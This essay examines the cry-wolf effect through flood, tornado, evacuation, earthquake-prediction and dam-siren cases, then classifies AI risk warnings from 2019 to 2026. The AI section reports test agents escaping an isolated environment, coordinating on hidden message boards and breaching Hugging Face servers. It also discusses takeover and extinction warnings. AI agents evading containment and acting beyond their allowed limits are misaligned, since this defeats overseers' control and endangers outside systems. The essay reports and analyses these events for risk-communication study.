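Preparedness reduces a flood's damage only if there was a warning. The damage is then multiplied by 0.2 to the power of preparedness, so full preparedness (a score of 1) prevents 80% of it. Suppose trust is 0.8 and memory is 0.4, which makes preparedness 0.6. A warned flood then does 0.2^0.6, or 38%, of the damage it would do to an unprepared town. Four false alarms lower trust to 0.4. If memory stays the same, preparedness falls to 0.4 and the next warned flood does 53% of the full damage.

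Sawada and colleagues compared this with an older model in which preparedness depends only on memory. In one run, a string of false alarms between years 430 and 440 lowered trust. A severe flood in year 452 then did more damage than it did in the older model, even though the forecaster had correctly warned of it.

When preparing costs nothing, the best warning threshold in the older model is close to zero because a false alarm does no harm. In the new model, the best threshold is still fairly high because each false alarm makes people less prepared for later floods. Sawada and colleagues call this an "implicit cost" of false alarms.

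The best threshold also depends on which mistakes damage trust most. It rises if a false alarm lowers trust by 0.8 and a missed flood lowers it by 0.1, and falls if those values are swapped. The gap between the two thresholds is larger when forecasts are accurate. With poor forecasts, only a narrow range of thresholds catches a reasonable number of floods without a great many false alarms, so forecasters have little room to adjust for trust.

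Trust matters more behind high levees, where floods are rare, than in places where frequent floods keep memories fresh and give forecasters many chances to earn trust with a correct warning. Behind high levees, people's memories of floods fade, and a forecaster may have to wait decades to make up for a false alarm.

Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data don't fully support their treatment of trust, and the equal steps of 0.1 look wrong for at least one real system. With those steps, trust grows only if hits outnumber false alarms and missed events combined. American tornado warnings have a FAR of about 70% and a POD of about 60%, or roughly 70 false alarms and 20 missed tornadoes for every 30 hits. At those rates, trust would keep falling unless a hit raised it at least three times as much as a mistake lowered it. Yet people in the southeastern survey considered tornado alerts fairly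 accurate. Either a hit affects trust much more than a mistake does, or people don't notice most of the mistakes.

### Evacuation orders as a game

In *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019) show that people can have good reason to ignore some evacuation orders even if they have never experienced a false alarm. Their model is a game between an authority and a person who may have to leave. The authority gets a signal, such as a smoke alarm or a bomb threat, that indicates high or low danger and is sometimes wrong. The person sees only whether the authority orders an evacuation, but knows how reliable the signals are and what the authority wants.

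Problems arise when the authority would evacuate people at a lower level of danger than they would choose themselves, typically because leaving is a greater burden on them than on the authority. In the invented example below, there is a real threat on 100 of 1,000 occasions, and the signal is right 80% of the time.

| Signal | Occasions | Real threats | Chance of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 260 | 80 | 31% |
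| Low danger | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |

Suppose the person will leave if the chance of a threat is at least 20%, while the authority wants them to leave if it is at least 2%. If the authority gave orders only after high-danger signals, an order would mean a 31% chance of a threat, and the person would always leave. But the authority would be tempted to give orders after low-danger signals too, because the chance of a threat after those is 2.7%, above its own threshold. If it always gave orders after both signals, an order would mean only a 10% chance, and the person would stay.

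In equilibrium, where neither the authority nor the person can do better by changing strategy, the authority gives an order after every high-danger signal and about 22% of low-danger ones. The chance of a threat after an order is then exactly 20%, so the person is indifferent between leaving and staying, and leaves only some of the time. If evacuating the person and issuing the order are each 1% as bad for the authority as the harm it fears, the person leaves about 59% of the time.

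Better detection solves the problem. If the signal were right 90% of the time, a low-danger signal would mean a 1.2% chance, below the authority's own threshold of 2%, so the authority would give orders only after high-danger signals, and the person would always leave. Rigos and colleagues therefore recommend investing in detection. Making orders more expensive to issue would also make them more credible, but would waste money.

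In discussing their results, Rigos and colleagues also recommend announcing drills in advance, though their game didn't include drills. An unannounced drill is an order given when there is no danger, so it makes every other order less informative. If the authority that gives orders only after the 260 high-danger signals also holds 200 unannounced drills, an order means a threat only 80 times in 460, or 17%, and the person stays. If the authority announces the drills, people can take part without mistaking them for emergencies, and any other order still means a 31% chance of a threat. Rigos and colleagues accept that unannounced drills can be worthwhile for other reasons, such as collecting data on how people behave.

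The game fits a bomb threat in an office better than a tornado warning, because the game assumes that the person knows how reliable the authority's information is and how often it gives orders on weak evidence. People in the tornado surveys had almost no idea of their county's FAR. Someone who overestimates the authority's accuracy will leave more often than the game predicts, at least until they discover their mistake.

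### Stating the probability instead

Roulston and Smith advised forecasters to state the probability and let people decide. A forecaster who issues a warning without a probability has to guess what protection costs people and how many false alarms they will tolerate. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), Bolton and Katok found that plain recommendations in a laboratory game were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities.

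*Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023) estimates what American households would gain if tornado warnings gave probabilities. Ugarov asked people in tornado-prone states what they would do at different tornado probabilities, then combined their answers with casualty statistics and a model of how often forecasters would issue each probability. Warnings with probabilities would prevent about seven deaths a year, in addition to the roughly 19 that existing warnings prevent. The paper values each death at $11.13 million and each injury at a hundredth of that.

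| Annual effect of adding probabilities | If everyone's time is worth the same | If some people's time is worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths and injuries | $84.6 million saved | $84.6 million saved |
| Time spent sheltering | $8.6 million lost | $54.8 million saved |
| Net saving | $76 million | $139.4 million |

The second estimate is higher because people with urgent things to do would shelter only when the probability is high, while people who can shelter easily would do so even when it is low.

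Most of the benefit comes from warning people at probabilities too low for an ordinary warning, and Ugarov recommends warning at 10% or even 5%. This is the opposite of raising the threshold to protect trust. Ugarov assumes that people would respond to a 10% warning as they said they would, however many earlier ones had been false alarms. If they got tired of such warnings, the savings would be smaller. The estimate also assumes that people who said they would look for more information would eventually shelter, which may overstate how many would do so when a tornado is minutes away.

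Howard and colleagues' estimate for businesses is far larger, at $2.3–7.6 billion a year. They surveyed nearly 500 firms in the Dallas–Fort Worth area. About 80% would take costly action, such as suspending work, after an ordinary tornado warning, but only 19% would do so at a stated probability of 25%. An average response costs a firm nearly $13,000, so even a small drop in the number of firms that respond saves a lot of money.

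This figure is a poor guide to whether the change would be good for society, because it leaves out deaths and injuries. Responding to a warning would save a firm very little property on average, since a tornado seldom hits any particular building in the warned area. By this measure, firms would save the most by ignoring every warning, and a cry-wolf effect would count as a benefit. Howard and colleagues also assume that forecasters would issue probabilities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% equally often, whereas Ugarov expects only 2.5% of forecasts to be above 50%.

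### Putting measured compliance into the models

All these calculations depend on an assumption about the cry-wolf effect. Roulston and Smith choose a value for λ, and Sawada and colleagues choose how far trust falls after a false alarm. Rigos and colleagues assume that people correctly work out how much danger an order implies. Ugarov, like Howard and colleagues, leaves out any loss of trust, which amounts to assuming no effect.

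It would be most useful to measure how much compliance changes with each additional point of FAR among people facing the same danger. Sawada's model would also require separate measurements of how a hit, a false alarm and a missed event affect the same people's response to the next warning. American forecasters raised their threshold after 2011 without either measurement.

The example below gives a rough idea of how much the answer matters. It uses Roulston and Smith's formula with C = 1 and L = 20, but replaces their invented compliance curve with estimates from the tornado surveys. It assumes that half of people comply when the threshold is 5%.

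| Effect of ten more points of FAR on the odds of complying | Best threshold | Average loss at the best threshold | Average loss at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (roughly the southeastern survey) | 5% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Multiplied by 0.82 (Trainor, any action) | 25% | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Multiplied by 0.61 (Trainor, sheltering) | 36% | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The best threshold could be anywhere from 5% to 36%, depending on which survey result is right, but the losses differ much less. Using 36% when there is no cry-wolf effect would make losses about 9% higher than necessary, and using 5% when the largest estimate of that effect is correct would make them about 22% higher. These percentages are only illustrative, because the event in the formula happens half the time and few of the counties surveyed had a FAR as low as the 32% to 48% in the example.

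## A failed earthquake prediction and a faulty dam siren

Hurricane and tornado warnings come from professional forecasters and nearly always involve a real storm. Two American cases were different. In 1990 a business consultant predicted a major earthquake in the Midwest on a particular date, and almost every seismologist rejected the prediction. In 2020 a siren went off in a small town in Washington State, signaling that the dam upstream had failed, but nothing was wrong with the dam.

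### Browning's prediction

Iben Browning had a doctorate in zoology, dozens of patents and a business newsletter that cost $225 a year, but he wasn't a seismologist. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993), written for the US Geological Survey, gives the fullest account of what happened.

Browning predicted a 50% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike around the small town of New Madrid, Missouri, on 2–3 December 1990, give or take two days. Three very large earthquakes had struck there in 1811–12. He thought an unusually strong tidal pull from the Sun and Moon would trigger a fault already under strain.

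Seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any given two-day period at about 1 in 60,000. The tidal force would not be very unusual either. It would be 0.6% stronger than a peak in December 1982 and 0.7% weaker than one in December 1964, and no significant earthquake had occurred on either date.

Many people believed Browning because he claimed to have predicted the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco. A recording of his talk showed that he had only expected several earthquakes around the world and perhaps "a volcano or two". About 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 occur each year, so this was a safe guess.

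He also had support from David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University. Stewart said he was unsure about the prediction, but told reporters that "you can't ignore the batting record". In October 1990 two newspapers revealed that Stewart had promoted a psychic's earthquake predictions in the 1970s.

### Preparations and a late rebuttal

Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million to add earthquake insurance to their policies. The National Guards of Missouri and Arkansas held earthquake drills. Up to 40,000 Missouri pupils stayed home on 3 December because their schools closed.

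Seismologists were slow to respond publicly. In May a group of state emergency agencies asked a federal panel to evaluate the prediction, but the panel thought it was too scientifically weak to deserve one. The panel changed its mind in September and published a detailed rebuttal on 18 October. The Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted its conclusion that there was "absolutely no scientific basis" for the prediction.

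By then a magnitude 4.7 earthquake had shaken the region and made Browning seem more credible, although nearly 20 earthquakes of about that size had struck the area since 1900. Schools kept announcing closures after the rebuttal.

Emergency agencies had also given out a lot of safety advice without saying whether the prediction was credible. Only Memphis State University routinely enclosed a rebuttal. Spence and colleagues had the impression that this made people near Memphis calmer, but they didn't measure it, and one of them, Arch Johnston, directed the university's earthquake centre.

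On 3 December more than 200 news organisations had reporters in New Madrid. The predicted earthquake didn't happen, and most of the reporters had left by midday on 4 December.

One quiet day can't refute a 50% chance. Suppose someone had thought Browning's method equally likely to be sound or worthless. The probability that it was sound should then have fallen from 50% to 33%:

0.5 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.33

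But Browning had also given roughly even chances of large earthquakes in Tokyo and California, and an 87% chance that at least one of the three would happen. None did, which lowers the probability to about 12%:

0.13 / (0.13 + 1) ≈ 0.12

He was also virtually certain of a major earthquake somewhere in a wide band of northern latitudes. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December, so people who knew about all his claims had good reason to dismiss his method.

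### Paying less attention to the next prediction

Atwood and Major tested the cry-wolf claim in a 1998 article, *Exploring the "Cry Wolf" Hypothesis*. They questioned a panel of people about a predicted earthquake. After it failed to occur, 46.7% said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction and 16.7% said they would pay more. These figures come from the article's abstract in Mileti, Bandy and colleagues (2006), *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions*. The abstract doesn't name the prediction, but it was probably Browning's, which received the kind of heavy media coverage that Atwood and Major describe.

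These people were much less forgiving than those in the southeastern tornado survey, most of whom said a false alarm would make them listen more. But paying less attention to the next earthquake prediction is sensible, because nobody can reliably predict the date of an earthquake. It would do harm only if they also stopped listening to seismologists about the long-term danger. At the time, seismologists put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the New Madrid zone at about 50% over the next 15 to 30 years.

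The abstract also doesn't separate people who had believed the prediction from those who hadn't. Sceptics who had never trusted earthquake predictions could give the same answer as believers who had lost trust and stopped listening.

Mileti and colleagues say this finding shows that people who have been through cancelled warnings are less likely to "believe and respond to" later ones. That overstates the finding, because the percentages measure how much attention people expected to give later warnings, and they had not received another warning to respond to.

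Atwood and Major thought the media had contributed substantially to the effect but had escaped blame for it. *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen* (Major and Atwood, 1997) found that, over time, some people considered news messages about an earthquake prediction more believable, others less, and others the same. A failed prediction doesn't seem to lower trust in everyone who passed it on.

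Insurance sales are the closest thing to a record of what people did. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. The drop isn't good evidence of a cry-wolf effect, since most people worried enough to buy cover had probably already bought it. Many of them still had it after Browning was proved wrong, so the failed prediction may have left some households better protected.

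Repeated surveys can show whether people who dismissed Browning also stopped preparing for earthquakes. John Farley reported four surveys taken before and after the predicted date. A grant summary on Grantome describes surveys in St. Louis and two smaller Missouri cities that ran from six weeks before the date until more than two years after it.

### The siren in Carnation

Carnation, a town of about 2,200 people, lies 14 river miles below the Tolt Dam, which the City of Seattle owns. For decades Seattle tested the town's warning sirens every Wednesday at noon. On Tuesday 28 July 2020, the sirens sounded with a recorded message: "The Tolt Dam has failed. Evacuate the area immediately." According to KUOW's *Multiple false alarms warning of a dam failure*, most of the town evacuated.

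The system had a safeguard against this. It monitored four signs of a dam failure, such as the level of the reservoir, and started a 20-minute countdown to the sirens only when two of them were present. Operators could use that time to check for a mistake. But the control panel malfunctioned and set off the sirens with no countdown, according to Seattle Public Utilities' *Tolt Dam Warning System False Alarm on July 28, 2020* (2020).

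| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:16 | Sirens sound |
| 11:17 | Operators confirm a false alarm |
| 11:26 | Operators finish calling other agencies |
| 11:34 | The control panel doesn't accept commands to stop the sirens |
| 11:54 | Sirens stop |

The utility therefore knew within about a minute that the dam was safe, but people in Carnation heard the message for 38 minutes. Roads jammed, and town officials couldn't find out whether the dam was failing. The utility replaced the panel and sped up an existing plan for a new siren system.

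Installing and testing the new system caused more false alarms, and by March 2024 there had been eight in under four years. The City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025) lists the causes of the unplanned soundings, including computer problems, water getting into equipment, a short circuit, human error and an unreadable display. KING 5's *Officials reveal cause of latest Tolt River Dam emergency system false alarm* reports that the utility blamed the last false alarm on a contractor's employee who hadn't followed procedures while working remotely.

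Two days after that alarm, the federal regulator wrote that the frequent tests and false alarms had made the sirens "detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety". Seattle turned them off and relied on phone alerts, broadcasts and other warnings.

The independent reviewers thought it would be nearly impossible to prevent further false alarms without simplifying the system. They suggested either removing the sirens or keeping a simpler version activated by a person, and recommended leaving the sirens off in the meantime. Carnation wanted the sirens back, partly because hikers and people on the river may not get phone alerts. City of Carnation's *Be Dam Ready* (2025) announced that Seattle had reconnected them at the town's request and would test them once a year. Seattle also agreed to pay the town $500,000, according to Valley Record's *A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible*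 (2025).

### Waiting to check

Collienne Becker, a resident who had thought she was going to die during the July 2020 alarm, told the magazine Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. The mayor, Jim Ribail, said he had driven to the evacuation site after later alarms and found nobody there. But the director of the town's senior centre said the experience had left her staff better prepared.

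Nobody seems to have measured what residents did. The independent reviewers worked from documents and interviews with agencies and local organisations, and their summary has no survey or count of people leaving. Ribail said people had stopped evacuating, but KING 5 reported that many residents left their homes in March 2024. Both could be true if people drove out of town instead of going to the official site. Traffic counts for the days of the eight alarms would be better evidence than either account.

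If people did stop evacuating, they had good reason to doubt the siren. Engineers put the dam's chance of failing at about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the town was getting about two false alarms a year. Assuming that the siren always sounds in a real failure, the chance that any one alarm was real was:

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 2) ≈ 1 in 20,000

With only one false alarm every 20 years, it would be about 1 in 500.

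Ignoring the siren would still have been a mistake. At $11.13 million, the value of a life used in Ugarov's tornado study, avoiding a 1 in 20,000 chance of death is worth about $560. That could justify a walk up the hill for someone whose house would be deep under water. Checking first is even better, because it takes little effort and the flood would take at least an hour and a half to arrive. Ten minutes of checking would leave at least 80 minutes to get away, whereas it would use up most of the average tornado warning.

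The reviewers suggested telling residents to respond to a simpler siren by looking for official information instead of leaving at once. This only works if residents can get a reliable answer quickly. In KING 5's *Carnation residents frustrated after another false alarm from Tolt River Dam*, a resident complained of not knowing whether an alarm was false or the dam had failed. The town says nobody has done a full study of how long an evacuation would take, so it isn't clear how much time people can spend checking.

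### A storm that turns away

A malfunction differs from other false alarms because it is unrelated to the danger. Raising a warning threshold prevents some false alarms but makes the system more likely to miss a dam failure. Repairing a leak or a faulty control panel doesn't have that drawback, so the models for choosing a threshold don't help with a broken siren.

| | Storm that turns away | Browning's prediction | Tolt siren |
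|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Forecasters and officials | A consultant with no standing in seismology | The dam owner's equipment |
| Danger at the time | A real storm nearby | About the same as on any other day | No sign of a dam failure |
| What people could see afterwards | Damage somewhere else | No earthquake | An intact dam |
| Sensible response next time | Take the warning seriously | Ignore his method | Check quickly, then leave if necessary |

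Mackie's point that people forgive false alarms they understand applies better to storms than to broken sirens. Explaining that a hurricane turned away supports the forecasters, because the danger was real and the storm could have kept coming. Explaining that a control panel broke shows people that the equipment was unreliable. In the terms Trainor's respondents used, only the storm warning was justified. Seattle's utility blamed a broken control panel at a public meeting six days after the first alarm, but other faults then caused seven more false alarms.

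Evidence from hurricanes fits this difference. Mileti and colleagues include the abstract of a 1991 review by Earl Baker, who drew on surveys after at least twelve hurricanes between 1961 and 1989. Baker concluded that the great majority of people who evacuate unnecessarily will leave again in future. Comparing these evacuees with people in Carnation can't show that visible reasons explain the difference, though, because few coastal towns have had eight false evacuation orders in four years.

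Other alarms without any hazard have had mixed effects. In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and the correction came 38 minutes later. In a follow-up survey described by Nautilus, at least one person said they could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time. Washington State's emergency agency has since admitted setting off tsunami sirens by mistake, which led to evacuations, according to Whatcom News' *WA Emergency Management Takes Blame for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026).

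A false alarm from a broken siren can also make people more afraid of the danger and less trusting of the warning. In the near-miss experiments, people who had escaped a storm felt safer, but the reviewers found that people in Carnation worried a great deal about the dam. They still ranked dam failure below severe weather, floods and earthquakes as a risk. The reviewers thought the false alarms might have reduced trust in the dam itself. Before Seattle turned the sirens off, Becker was leaving town every Wednesday to avoid the test.

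## AI risk warnings that were followed by mild outcomes, 2019 to 2026

A tornado warning covers a marked area for less than an hour, so anyone can check the next morning whether it was right. Few AI warnings are as easy to check. Many give no date or probability, and many concern systems that nobody has built yet, so a year without the harm doesn't refute them. We can't classify an AI warning as a false alarm without knowing what harm people warned of and which system they expected to cause it.

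### GPT-2 and the delayed release

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write realistic paragraphs. The company released only a small version and withheld the full one "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It was worried about fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse, but gave no probability or date for these harms.

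OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In August, it wrote that it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but might change its mind if people misused the one it had just released or if its research partners found problems. It released the largest version in November, nine months after the first announcement.

By then OpenAI had concluded that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, that the model could be adapted for misuse and that its output was hard to detect (Synced, 2019). But OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual cases, and it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

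Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that OpenAI was creating one. On that view the delay was partly a drill, and a drill can make later warnings less credible if the public mistakes it for an emergency, as in Rigos and colleagues' evacuation game.

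OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm for that model but partly right about later ones. OpenAI had expected misuse to become more likely as AI writing improved. In May 2024 it reported shutting down five covert influence operations that had used its newer models, though none had gained much of an audience.

A response to an AI warning may prevent the harm and make the warning look false, whereas sheltering from a tornado can't stop it. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 is a fairly weak explanation for the apparent lack of major misuse, because the full model has been public since November 2019 and no major case seems to have followed. OpenAI also admitted that determined people could build a copy without waiting for a release.

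The delay did the public almost no harm, but critics still bring it up. Fat Tail Daily (2026), an investment newsletter, notes that Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI during the delay, later co-founded its rival Anthropic. It accuses him of making "too dangerous to release" a way to launch products. It also cites his warning that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which can't be judged until about 2030.

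### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024, surveyed about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The report warned that false information could disrupt elections in several countries, and that AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce. The experts ranked risks by severity, so they gave no probability that an election would be disrupted.

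Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary that month, thousands of voters received phone calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. Biden won the primary easily.

Studies after the main elections found much less disruption than many had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. They found no evidence that the fakes changed any result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

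The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 AI fakes in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and they thought the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

These findings are limited because researchers can't count the fakes that people sent each other privately, and Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure. An effect of a few hundred votes would also be practically impossible to detect.

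People who gave the warnings can argue that companies and governments took precautions because of them. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused about 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the presidential election. Many requests were probably jokes, and anyone determined to make a fake could use a program with fewer restrictions. The precautions may have helped, but they are unlikely to be the main reason so little happened.

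The claim that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections was therefore mostly a false alarm, though it was partly borne out in New Hampshire. Romania is harder to classify, because its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election that December. The case mainly concerned a coordinated TikTok campaign and undeclared spending, so it supports the Forum's broader warning about disinformation much better than the claim about AI fakes.

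### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

AI agents are programs that can plan and use other software to complete long tasks. In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an environment meant to isolate them and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests.

CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that about 1,200 agents that weren't supposed to communicate posted more than 70,000 messages on a hidden message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. In a separate incident, agents attacked OpenAI's own internal networks more than once. In the days after the attack became public, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also reached outside networks during tests, apparently on a smaller scale. Researchers later found about 18,000 more messages between OpenAI agents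 on an obscure German wiki, going back to May.

People had warned for years that AI systems might act outside the limits set for them, usually without giving a date or a probability. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who founded the Meta team that tested AI hacking abilities, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that the breach didn't surprise people who had long worked on AI safety. He was alarmed because the companies could have predicted it and hadn't taken basic precautions.

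The breach is best described as a near miss, in the wider sense that hurricane researchers use. It wasn't a false alarm, because it did happen. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and Hugging Face's security team detected them. No ordinary users are known to have been harmed, but agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done much more damage.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, rejects this reading. He argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted its agents, which simply followed a logical path to an outside server. In his view, OpenAI had either permitted them to reach Hugging Face or built its restrictions badly. He criticises commentators who wrote of an "emergent AI society" and cites an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that blamed human decisions.

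He is probably right that some of the language was overblown. But the breach is still a near miss even if the restrictions were badly built, because people could build the next ones just as badly.

Some sceptics of AI hype also took the breach seriously. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus stressed that this was a training exercise with some safeguards switched off and that the agents were following instructions to solve a test, but he still thought it should be a wake-up call. A month later, in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's criticism of a viral post that described the agents as successive "secret AI civilizations". Seth objected to the language but agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies needed much better ways to contain them.

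People can describe the breach, like the near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's hurricane experiments, either as harmless or as a narrow escape. A report that agents got into another company's servers is reassuring if it adds that no customers were harmed, but not if it adds that nobody at OpenAI seems to have been watching. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, favours the second approach. She proposes a council that would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of such incidents, then set out the evidence for and against it.

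The classification could still change. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits, had six days and limited records. According to Higgins, METR's report didn't assess how well the safeguards worked or how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked.

### Hacking models that the government held back

In 2026 the US government temporarily blocked the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because tests suggested that the models were dangerously good at finding security flaws. Saxe thinks this warning went too far, and he would have released the models sooner. He said that defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still mostly relied on tricking people and on already known flaws.

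This is some evidence that the warning overstated the danger, but it doesn't settle whether the warning was right. The government acted on the warning, so nobody knows what an immediate release would have done. Attackers may also need time to learn how to use new tools.

Since the early 2000s, security specialists have also predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a computer attack with effects comparable to those of a military strike. No such attack has happened. RUSI's *AI and Cyber* argues that exaggerated fears have led to misguided security policy before and could do so again with AI.

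Saxe thinks the attack could still come, despite two decades of false alarms. Two years ago, he said, AI models could do perhaps half of the first step of a cyberattack, and now they can carry out all the steps. This makes past false alarms a less reliable guide to the next warning for AI than for tornadoes, which don't get stronger every year.

### Extinction within a decade

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of extinction in the next ten years at more than 10%, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

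Coxon gave a date without a probability, and Hubinger gave a probability for a later date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) seems to have combined these claims into a chance of more than 10% by 2030. Readers who remember that version may decide in 2031 that Hubinger was wrong, although his ten-year period will have more than five years left.

Even the full ten years would tell us little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10% and that there is no risk at all. If ten years pass safely, the probability that the 10% figure was right falls only from 50% to 47%:

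0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.47

If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, four safe years would lower it to 49%. Most people who give such warnings expect the risk to grow as AI improves, which would make safe early years even less informative.

Extinction warnings also can't build up a record of hits, because nobody would be left to count one. Anyone who checks old extinction warnings will therefore find a false-alarm ratio of 100%, however good the forecasts were.

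The Irish Times also compared two studies from 2023. In one, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. The other, which included 89 "superforecasters" with good records of prediction, gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. The deadlines and outcomes differ, but this can hardly explain an 80-fold gap. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but concludes that the spread shows how little anyone knows.

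Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year. His deadline will be the first to arrive, in September 2027, but the warning may be hard to judge even then, because a swarm could be capable of a takeover without attempting it.

| Warning | Stated likelihood | Stated date | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will misuse GPT-2 | None | None | False alarm for GPT-2, partial hit for later models |
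| AI fakes will disrupt elections | None | Two years from January 2024 | Mostly a false alarm, with a partial hit |
| AI agents will act outside their limits | None | None | Near miss |
| New models will enable serious cyberattacks | None | None | Unresolved |
| AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | None | About 2030 | Unresolved |
| A swarm could take over the internet | "Could" | September 2027 | Unresolved |
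| AI could kill everyone (Coxon) | "Could" | End of the decade | Unresolved |
| AI will kill everyone (Hubinger) | More than 10% | 2036 | Unresolved |

### The accusation of crying wolf

Coxon's post set off a public argument over whether people in the AI industry were crying wolf. Jones (2026) writes in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, that they have "long been crying wolf" to advertise the power of their products. He complains that journalists repeat round numbers like 10% without asking for evidence, so the public no longer knows what to believe.

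Many of Jones's examples aren't warnings. He cites Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would disappear within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse, and Elon Musk's prediction of a person on Mars within ten years. These show that technology executives make bad forecasts, which is a good reason to doubt their numbers. But executives who exaggerate what their products will achieve might just as easily understate the dangers. Jones thinks AI could help build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he worries that talk of extinction distracts from those risks.

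In *The Boy Who Cried AI*, an article in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Hendershott (2026) says the public dismisses AI warnings because other people's warnings about climate change, the pandemic and cryptocurrency were false or exaggerated. She writes that AI researchers may be right, but that they are speaking to a society that has stopped believing alarms.

Her example is her century-old house by the ocean. She says Al Gore once assured people like her that their homes would be lost to the sea. The house is still standing, though her flood insurance costs much more than it did. Sea levels have kept rising, so her experience resembles the harmless near misses in the hurricane experiments. She feels safe because her house has survived, even as the risk grows.

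If Hendershott is right that distrust spreads from one subject to another, an AI researcher could lose credibility without raising a false alarm. But distrust doesn't always spread that far, since not everyone trusted the news media less after the failed earthquake prediction. Hendershott gives no figures for AI.

Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) says that the purpose of the warnings is to push up share prices. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that politicians were already using the warnings to call for hearings and pauses, which would hurt companies preparing to go public. It adds that individual whistleblowers can gain from book deals and podcast appearances, and that the estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is guesswork.

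Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* gives the most detailed defence. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Sam Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. The post also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

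This is strong evidence that most of these people mean what they say, but it doesn't show that they are right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (AI as Normal Technology) that the extinction warnings are sincere but wrong, and that they make AI less safe by drawing attention away from better-supported risks. The cry-wolf effect doesn't depend on lying, and the forecasters who issued the false tornado warnings in Joplin were sincere too.

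The software engineer Bryan Cantrill replied to Coxon with a story about mistakes he made when he was young, which, according to Willison (2026), had caused needless panic among people who knew less about the technology. Sincere experts can frighten others for no good reason, but one engineer's experience is weak evidence of how often AI researchers do so.

### The case for raising the alarm anyway

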